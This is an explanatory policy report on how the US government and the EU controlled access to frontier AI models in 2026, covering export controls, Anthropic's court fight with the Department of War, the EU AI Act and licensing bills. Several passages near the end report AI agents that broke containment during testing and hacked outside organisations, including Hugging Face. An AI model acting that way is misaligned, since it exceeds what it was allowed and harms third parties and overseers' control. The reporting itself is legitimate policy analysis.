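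The second letter retained the theory that using the model is an export. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos* observes that the letter dealt explicitly with deemed exports when it exempted the foreign employees of listed organisations. These employees would not have needed an exemption if using the model were not an export.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. It argues that Commerce exceeded its statutory authority and that the models and their answers are "informational materials", which US sanctions law protects from some controls. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the government can argue that the court has nothing left to strike down. If the court dismisses the case for that reason, a future Commerce Secretary could issue a similar order by letter, using the same legal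 theory.

### GPT-5.6 and the choice of first users

OpenAI received no such letter. It previewed its plans and the models' capabilities for the government before announcing GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter. OpenAI had intended an open launch, but at the government's request it began with "a small group of trusted partners" and told officials who the partners were.

*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that about 20 organisations were in the preview group, all with government approval. OpenAI did not disclose their names or types. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during the preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which relies on a report in The Information.

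Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary and contrasted it with Anthropic's. Nobody ordered OpenAI to agree to a limited launch, but it did so two weeks after its main competitor had lost its two newest models. Altman called the limited launch "bad news", and the company wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes that report as evidence that companies now need approval to release a model.

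On 17 July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating which organisations could use frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the summary of that report in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), the partner lists for Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now required government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House responded that participation was "voluntary".

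Both accounts could be true if developers are free to stay out of the programme but officials choose the customers of any developer that joins. The executive order describes a similar arrangement, except that the developer and the government select partners together.

After 30 June, no licence requirement remained, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to give Mythos 5 to more Glasswing partners in the US and abroad. This suggests that the company could not decide on its own which partners got access, which is consistent with CNBC's report.

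### The unpublished framework

The order's 60-day deadline for the voluntary framework was 1 August. On 3 August, an official confirmed that the framework was finished and that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official gave no details of its contents. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the White House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would use it.

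The document was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the document covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The document does not appear to have become public by early December.

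Members of Congress have asked for explanations. A House letter to Lutnick on 18 June said the order against Anthropic appeared to be a "significant new application" of export powers, with consequences for the whole industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Several senators later wrote to the administration about the framework. These letters have no legal force, so officials can choose how fully to answer.

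Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. If the NSA published its tests, a developer could train a model to do badly on them to stay below the threshold, and an adversary could learn which attacks worry the agency most. Naming the trusted partners would carry the same risk as naming OpenAI's Astra testers. But officials could publish the criteria for choosing partners, the deadline for a decision and the way to contest it without revealing the tests. They could probably also describe the threshold in general terms, as OpenAI does for the "Critical" level in its rulebook.

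The basic rule-of-law objection to secrecy is that people cannot follow, predict or challenge a rule they cannot read. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in predictable rules, but a hospital that wanted early access would also object to secret ones, even though it has no model to sell.

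Secret criteria also hide what kind of reason officials have for refusing access, since an applicant would receive the same refusal whatever the reason. Officials might turn down a penetration-testing firm because it stores passwords carelessly, because they see little value in its work, or because its owner has criticised the president. The first reason is technical, the second is moral, and the third is an abuse of power.

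The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, gives two hypothetical examples of favoritism. The administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. It could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The Center has no evidence that either has happened, but the public might never find out if one did.

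### The September accord

At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They agreed on these dates:

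- By 31 December 2026, the companies form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety.
- By the same day, they announce a process for controls that monitor whether models behave as intended, for example that they do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, they have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- Also by 31 January, they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

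The deadlines do not make the accord enforceable, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor calling it "nonbinding".

These commitments deal mainly with models that do things their developers did not intend, and none of them covers who may use a model or for what. A model that did exactly what an approved customer asked could pass every check, whether the customer was protecting a power station or attacking one. An external auditor might find that a company screens its customers badly, but would have no say in which purposes the company approves.

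### Allies and foreign users

Foreign users had the least protection. The June order applied equally to citizens of allied and hostile countries. The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the order made no exception for its British staff. Axios reported that losing the models had set back the cyber capabilities of US allies.

The 26 June letter restored access to Mythos 5 for what Anthropic called a set of US organisations. A German engineer could use the model again at a listed American bank but not at a bank in Frankfurt. Glasswing's international partners were still waiting for access when the licence requirement ended on 30 June.

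The executive order gives allied governments no role in setting the threshold or choosing partners. It also lets US agencies examine a covered model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it. The NSA, which breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, is one of the agencies running the system. Allies have good reason to want the same head start for their own defenders, but because the framework is unpublished, they cannot tell whether American developers are allowed to offer it.

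Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check for software that sends requests to a controlled model in the background, as well as for people who log in to it directly. For example, an American firm's sales staff in Toronto might be using Fable 5 through a customer database without knowing it. Mondaq asked more broadly how far foreign businesses should depend on American AI tools when a sudden change in US policy can cut off access.

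Anthropic has since updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. That data would help it comply with another such order without shutting out its American customers. It would also make the next order politically easier for the government to impose, because fewer Americans would notice.

### Whether this is licensing

Anthropic was subject to licensing in the ordinary sense between 12 and 30 June. The company received a letter saying that it needed a licence, and the only doubt is whether the Commerce Department had the power to require one. The dispute over "de facto licensing" concerns the rest of the year. The term means government control over release or access that works like a licence though no statute creates one.

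The Center for American Progress argues that the administration now decides what standards frontier models must meet, who gets early access and when the models are released. It says the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, although no single step created one. It sees the June controls as an implicit threat to every future frontier model, which would explain why OpenAI agreed to a request it disliked.

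The administration presents itself as an opponent of regulation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the order, credits the president with eliminating "overreaching and harmful AI policies". Clause (c) disclaims any licensing requirement. The administration can also point out that the export controls lasted only 18 days and OpenAI received clearance less than two weeks after the limited launch.

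A developer that declined to take part would break no rule in the executive order. But it would know that Commerce could send it a letter the same day, without interagency review, and that a court challenge could take far longer than the developer could delay a product launch. Anthropic had spent weeks before Fable 5's release testing its safeguards with the government, and lost the model anyway. After getting it back, the company promised government testers earlier access to its models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious bypasses and a share of its computing power, though no law required it to.

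The charge therefore seems right for Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. It is harder to say whether it holds for the whole industry or still held in December. The reports of officials approving individual customers date from June and July, and they rest largely on unnamed sources and on Altman's reported remarks to his staff. The framework might have confirmed the practice or ended it.

Informal control has some advantages for the companies. Officials can lift a restriction in days, as they did for GPT-5.6, and no agency has to write lengthy rules for a technology that changes every few months. But officials can impose a restriction just as quickly, which leaves developers as exposed to sudden changes as the users of their own access programmes.

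The Center accepts that the government may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. Under such a law, a judge could have asked for the evidence behind the June order. The law would also need criteria for choosing trusted partners, or officials could keep choosing them much as they did in June.

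## Anthropic and the US Department of War: use limits set by a supplier

Months before the export controls of June, Anthropic was in a dispute with another part of the US government over what a customer may do with a model it has paid for. The Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department then declared the company a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of defence work. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

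### The two uses Anthropic refused

Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the lawsuits, set out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of War signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial policy. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

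Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or enforce those two bans through the software, so it had to trust the department to keep to the contract.

Anthropic's objection to surveillance is mainly moral. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the company's chief executive called AI-driven mass surveillance of Americans "incompatible with democratic values" (Amodei, 2026). He gave the example of records of people's movements, web browsing and associations, which the government can already buy without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. He argued that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up.

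Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, is mostly technical. Amodei wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to run them and would endanger soldiers and civilians. Anthropic offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable, but he said the department did not accept. He also wanted proper oversight, which he said did not yet exist.

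Amodei's objections to autonomous weapons and to surveillance rest on different kinds of reason. If a model never made mistakes, most of his case against autonomous weapons would disappear, but his case against surveillance would get stronger because the model would be better at it.

Anthropic did not always separate these reasons. In January, Amodei told the department by email that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave. In a court declaration, the company said that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". A company can honestly hold both views, but the department could have answered only the first with test results.

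### From contract talks to a ban

In autumn 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans.

Amodei negotiated with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a ban. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility, but Michael took it as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations.

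On 9 January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and told him to accept the term by 5 pm on 27 February. Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused. He also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, under which the government could have compelled Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was treating Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

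At 3:47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Department of War and others. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letter on 4 March as well.

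The letter was based on a four-page risk analysis by Michael, the official negotiating the contract. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

### What the designation does

Hegseth used two laws that define supply-chain risk differently. Section 3252 of the US defence procurement code covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it, as quoted in the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

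Under either law, the department can refuse to buy from a supplier and can keep the supplier's products out of what other contractors sell to the department. For example, a company that writes targeting software for the army might have to stop using Claude for that work but could still use it in a product for supermarkets. Amodei (2026) read the designation this narrowly in *Where things stand with the Department of War* and said the vast majority of customers were unaffected. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, a contractor has to remove Claude only after a contracting officer tells it to in writing.

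Hegseth's post went much further than the law allowed. Read literally, it barred an airline that carries soldiers from using Claude to answer passengers' emails. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to order such a ban.

Even the narrower ban seriously threatened Anthropic. The company estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns about being associated with the company.

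### The court rulings

Anthropic had to sue twice because each law has its own route to court. Challenges under the 2018 Act go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). The company filed both cases on 9 March, and the courts have issued four main rulings.

| Date (2026) | Court | Legal ground | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District Court, Northern California | Anthropic was likely to win | Blocked the president's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation until judgment |
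| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic had not met the strict test for an emergency stay | Left the ban under the 2018 Act in force, but sped up the case |
| 27 August | District Court, Northern California | Retaliation for speech, lack of due process, and misuse of section 3252 | Set aside the section 3252 designation and made the block permanent |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit, by 2–1 | The 2018 Act requires no bad motive | Upheld the ban under that Act |

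The judges based their April ruling on the balance of harms, weighing a financial risk to one company against court interference with military technology "during an active military conflict" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). They did not yet decide whether the ban was lawful.

In August, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Much of her evidence came from the officials' own words. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "rhetoric", and Michael's memo listed Anthropic's hostility "through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Lin also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by giving Anthropic no chance to respond before the ban.

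That chance could have made a difference, since Michael's main fear was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it, and the government did not dispute this in court. Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary and does not cover a supplier who openly insists on a contract term.

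The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the broader wording of the 2018 Act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and that the department could reasonably fear more such restrictions on work it considered necessary. The majority counted this as a risk that Anthropic would "manipulate" the product. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but held that its motives were irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

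Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) identifies two pieces of evidence behind that conclusion. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms. Lin read both incidents differently. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. In the second case, she found that an executive had asked about an operation and that Amodei then told the department the company had no objection.

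Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 Act also required malicious intent. At the hearing in May, she had called the ban "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The majority said it did not disagree with Lin's ruling, and the two decisions are compatible on the wording of the two laws. They are harder to reconcile on the facts. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism drove the government's actions, but the D.C. Circuit found that the ban under the 2018 Act resulted from the refused contract term and had nothing to do with the company's advocacy.

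The government needed only one of the two designations to survive for the department to keep Claude out of its contracts. The rest of the federal government can still buy it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

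### "Any lawful use" and OpenAI's deal

Hegseth's January order affects every AI company that sells to the department, whatever happens to Anthropic. Until then, a supplier could negotiate a list of banned uses, as Anthropic did. Under the order's "any lawful use" term, a supplier can prohibit only uses that are already illegal, and it must accept that limit or give up the sale.

The term also changes who interprets the limits. If a contract bans mass surveillance, the two sides can argue about what "mass" means, and a court can settle the question as a contract dispute. If the contract refers only to the law, the department's lawyers decide first whether a programme is lawful, and the supplier may never learn that the programme exists.

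Signing the contract may not satisfy the department either. The government told Lin's court that Anthropic might secretly build its moral views into a future model regardless of what the contract said. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning makes this a problem for other developers, since they also train their models to refuse some requests. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that the government could use the 2018 Act against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

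OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei wrote that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the department had supposedly agreed on was "safety theater". He was writing about a direct competitor on the day his company lost its largest military customer, so his opinion should carry somewhat less weight.

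If the safety layer consists of filters, OpenAI chose a different kind of limit from Anthropic's. A filter works even when the user ignores the contract, but it may also block a legitimate request at a bad moment, which is the danger that worried the D.C. Circuit. The main difference would be that the department agreed to OpenAI's filters as part of its purchase, whereas it had asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions.

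OpenAI is stricter than Anthropic in at least one respect. Its trusted-access terms for government cyber users forbid offensive operations, which Anthropic's policy for the department allowed.

### Who should set the limits?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military. The accusation has a serious democratic argument behind it. Americans can vote out a president, and Congress can stop paying for a weapon, but the public has no control over Anthropic's chief executive. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a product the military relies on.

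But "veto" exaggerates Anthropic's power, because the company could refuse to let the department use Claude for surveillance but could not stop the department from using other tools. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers. The charge would be much stronger if one model were far better than the rest, or if every developer set the same limits. The charge had some force in early 2026, when the military kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks had failed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

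Anthropic wanted to sell Claude with conditions that continued to apply once the department had it, which makes it harder for its defenders to appeal to a seller's ordinary freedom to refuse. Everyone in the dispute agrees that the department may choose its suppliers, and it seems fair that suppliers may also choose what they sell. But if a firm declines to make artillery shells, the army can still buy them elsewhere, whereas it would be intolerable for a firm to sell the shells and then approve each target.

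Anthropic's conditions were quite different from that. It fixed both bans in advance, and Amodei said it had never objected to a particular operation. A closer comparison is a drug company that sells an anaesthetic to prison hospitals on condition that nobody uses it in executions. The prison may find the condition annoying, but knows about it before buying. The offer to grant exceptions by telephone was less wise, because Anthropic's staff would have had to judge individual operations.

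The supplier's freedom to refuse also does not settle how far the buyer may go in response. Lin thought the department could have just stopped buying Claude. The department replied that Claude would then remain in other contractors' products. That is a reasonable worry, but Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already deal with risky subcontractors, and she found nothing in the record to explain why those rules were inadequate.

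Amodei's argument about outdated law is the best reason for a supplier to set moral limits. When Congress wrote the rules on buying personal data, a government that bought millions of records still needed people to read them. Models can now do that reading, so "any lawful use" allows more surveillance each time they improve, without any vote to change the law.

One objection to limits set by a supplier is that Congress should change the law instead, since other companies have moral views too. A developer might refuse to help with immigration enforcement, or with investigations of a political movement it supports. People who welcome Anthropic's ban on surveillance might not want a company they dislike to have the same power. However, a contractual ban leaves Congress free to act, and until Congress does, the ban restricts only the use of one supplier's product.

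NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* notes that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. Even if it never does, the bans would still burden its officers, who would have to work out where they begin. A programme that tracks 10,000 Americans who have contacted a foreign terrorist group might or might not count as mass surveillance, and an officer could reasonably prefer to ask a government lawyer rather than a supplier.

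The department's most practical concern is that a supplier might withdraw a tool while it is in use. A commander who plans an operation around Claude could lose lives if it stopped working. Anthropic can answer most of this concern, because it cannot switch off an installed model and Amodei promised to keep Claude available for as long as a handover required.

The remaining danger is that a new model might refuse tasks that the old one performed, and the department would have to choose between an outdated model and an unpredictable one. Katsas observed at the May hearing that AI would be totally different three months later. The department reduces the risk by testing each version before use and deciding when to install it, but no set of tests can cover every order that a user might give any supplier's model in a war. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude is no riskier in this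 respect than other "black box" models, so the argument supports better testing and a second supplier more than it supports a ban on Anthropic alone.

The courts decided whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic and whether the company met a definition of supply-chain risk. Nobody outside the dispute ruled on the two uses themselves. An independent laboratory could have addressed Anthropic's technical objection by testing whether Claude reliably distinguishes a soldier from a farmer, but the surveillance question needed a legislature to decide it.

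Anthropic's contract worked much like a licence, since it gave an approved user access to a powerful model and excluded one purpose on mainly moral grounds. But a regulator can usually enforce its conditions, and an applicant cannot punish it for setting them. Anthropic could do little to enforce its two bans, and its customer could exclude it from other companies' defence work as well.

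## The EU AI Act and proposals to license frontier AI

The European Union's legislature rules on uses of AI directly. In 2024 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the AI Act, which bans a short list of practices. The Act does not require a licence to use or release a model. Campaigners and US senators have proposed licences, but most of their proposals specify much less about what people may do with AI.

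### The practices that Europe bans

Article 5 of the Act lists the prohibited practices, and most of it has applied since February 2025. It bans AI that manipulates people through subliminal or deceptive techniques, or that exploits their age, disability or poverty, but only if the AI causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A shop's chatbot that flatters elderly customers into a small, unnecessary purchase is probably within the law, but one that flatters them out of their savings is not. Psychologists and economists could help a court distinguish such cases.

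Other bans would make sense even if the technology never made a mistake. The Act prohibits social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or more harshly than their behaviour warrants. It also prohibits using people's faces or other biometric data to infer their religion, politics or sexual orientation. The grounds for this ban are moral, because a system that inferred these traits perfectly would be more objectionable than one that guessed.

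The EU AI Act bans the use of AI to read emotions at work and in schools for two reasons. Its recitals, which give the legislature's reasoning, question whether the science is reliable across different people and cultures, and cite the power that employers and schools have over the people they would be watching. Better science would answer only the first objection. Even so, the Act allows exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

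The Act's rule on live facial recognition by the police is the one most like a licence. The Act generally forbids the police to use the technology in public places, but lets member states allow it for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted child, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. The legislature wrote the list of permitted purposes, and the judge or authority decides whether each request falls within it.

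Scientists have no formal vote on which AI practices Article 5 prohibits. The Commission, the EU's executive, must review the list every year, but only the legislature can change it.

### AI-generated intimate images

The legislature expanded the Act's prohibitions in 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), the Act has prohibited AI-generated intimate content made without consent and AI-generated child sexual abuse material since 2 December.

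The first of these bans prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system in the EU to create realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the exception, which requires that person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent".

Suppose a plastic surgeon uses software to show a patient how her breasts would look after an operation. The picture is realistic, intimate and recognisably hers, but it is lawful if she has explicitly agreed to it. If a stranger uploads her holiday photograph to a similar program, the output could be nearly identical, but the system would be illegal. The two programs may be equally accurate and secure, so an engineer could not tell from the software alone which one is illegal.

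Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, defends the ban on grounds of harm, calling such images "a form of gender-based violence", according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The harm is real, but the ban does not require proof of it. An app that made the image for one customer and then deleted it would still break the rule, even if the woman depicted never found out. The text therefore treats the act as wrong in itself, although the harm it often does helped make the case for legislating.

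The ban on child abuse material is broader because it uses a definition from an older EU directive that includes realistic images. A system can therefore be illegal even if its output shows no real child.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped write the ban, thought the Commission had lacked the tools and perhaps the determination to deal with the problem. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes his conclusion that, instead of reprimanding platforms, "we should tackle the technology behind it and ban it". According to the same article, the ban also covers services that do not protect adequately against this misuse. It can therefore apply to general-purpose image generators, whose makers never intended them for undressing people.

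What counts as adequate protection is partly a technical question, because it depends on testing how often a filter fails, how easily users get round it and how many innocent pictures it blocks. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Officials will therefore settle many of the practical limits of the ban, but they cannot decide to allow such images.

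National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement, and victims can complain to them or go to court. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On the first day, the Commission also used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services. That was a sensible place to start, because an app's maker may be outside the EU and hard to reach. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, expects the ban to make the images harder to create and to push large companies towards better safeguards.

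### A scientific panel that can raise the alarm

The Act regulates general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT, separately from particular uses of AI. The AI Office supervises the companies that provide these models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The provider of such a model must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

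*Article 68*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, provides for a panel of scientists "intended to support the enforcement activities" under the Act. The Commission selects its members for their expertise. The panel's main power comes from Article 90, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*. The panel "may provide a qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or belongs in the systemic-risk class. After an alert, the Commission "may exercise the powers" it has to investigate. Because both provisions use "may", neither the panel nor the Commission has to act.

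The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. A majority of the panel's members must vote for an alert, which means at least 31 of the current 60.
2. The panel sends the AI Office its reasons and evidence through a secure channel.
3. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act. It can ask for more information first, and the two weeks do not start until the alert is complete.
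4. If the AI Office decides to take no measures, it closes the alert.

The panel also has to go through the AI Office to get information from a developer. At least a third of the members must back the request, and the AI Office can refuse it as unnecessary or disproportionate. If it agrees, only the two or three members working on the task see the answers.

This is stronger than ordinary consultation, because the panel can raise a problem without being asked and get a decision quickly. But its members cannot stop a release, order a test or fine anyone. They also depend on the Commission, which appoints them for two years and chooses one of them as chair after hearing their recommendation. The Commission's AI Office and Joint Research Centre jointly provide the panel's secretariat.

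The Commission appointed the panel of independent experts on 1 June 2026, according to its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Commission's powers to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August. On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not properly described their training data.

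Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that in October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. It was unclear whether the Act covered models that escape while a company is testing them, because it largely exempts testing done before a model goes on the market, which is sensible if tests stay in the laboratory.

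The panel held a special meeting about these incidents on 9 October and then helped to write the Commission's questions to the two companies. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had broken containment, whether the case had affected the EU, and what the company had changed since. On 23 November the members met in person for the first time to plan their work on subjects including cyber risk and biological weapons. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes this work and mentions no qualified alert. So far the panel seems to have had its influence by working with the AI Office, which is probably easier than getting 31 members to vote for an alert.

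The panel can issue an alert only about a risk, not simply because its members find a use degrading. The boundary is a little blurred, because the Act counts damage to fundamental rights as a systemic risk and the Commission may appoint experts in rights and equality. The EU gets its ethical advice mainly from another body, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies. In November, that group and the Commission's chief scientific advisers issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, which recommends slower deployment and stronger testing for high-risk or hard-to-reverse uses. Neither group of advisers can ban a use.

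### Why the Act is not a licence

A company can release a frontier model in Europe without waiting for the Commission's approval, but it has to meet the Act's duties. Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission can investigate after release, order changes and impose fines. In serious cases, it can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

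The Act also does not determine who may use the most capable models. A security firm that wants to test a hospital's network still has to apply to Anthropic or OpenAI, and the AI Office has no part in the decision. Article 5 gives the firm no recourse if the developer refuses it or admits a larger competitor instead. The EU has made firm public decisions about a few purposes but left access to the developers, and to the US government when it intervenes under Executive Order 14409 or export law.

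### What Congress has considered

American proposals for licensing go back at least to May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he favoured an agency to license the most capable AI. The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a one-page framework that September.

The senators proposed an independent body to license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to test its models before release, manage their risks and report incidents. The framework did not set a threshold for "advanced" or give scientists a defined role. The senators separately asked Congress to prohibit sexual deepfakes of real people, AI-generated child abuse material and election interference.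 As under the EU Act, a regulator would supervise the models and the legislature would decide which uses to ban.

The framework was an outline and never became law. In September 2025 the same two senators introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require the Department of Energy to run a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. A developer that did not take part could not deploy its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

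The bill falls short of a full licensing scheme because, although developers must take part in the programme and hand over what the department asks for before they can deploy a system, it sets no standard that the system must meet. If the department's testers reported that a system was likely to escape human control, Congress would have to decide what to do. The bill also asks the department for a plan for permanent oversight, so a full licensing scheme might follow. Under the current bill, the testers would have no reason to ask what customers want the system for.

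According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would instead require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, also with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A developer that meets these requirements would not need anyone's permission to serve a particular customer or purpose. The Act was still a bill when De Mooy wrote in August. It and the Risk Evaluation Act will both lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless Congress passes them first.

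After OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July, US lawmakers also proposed a "kill switch", which Soares describes as a way for developers to suspend or shut down a model in the face of severe risk. A power like this works after release and stops every use at once, so a hospital using the model for security would lose access at the same time as criminals.

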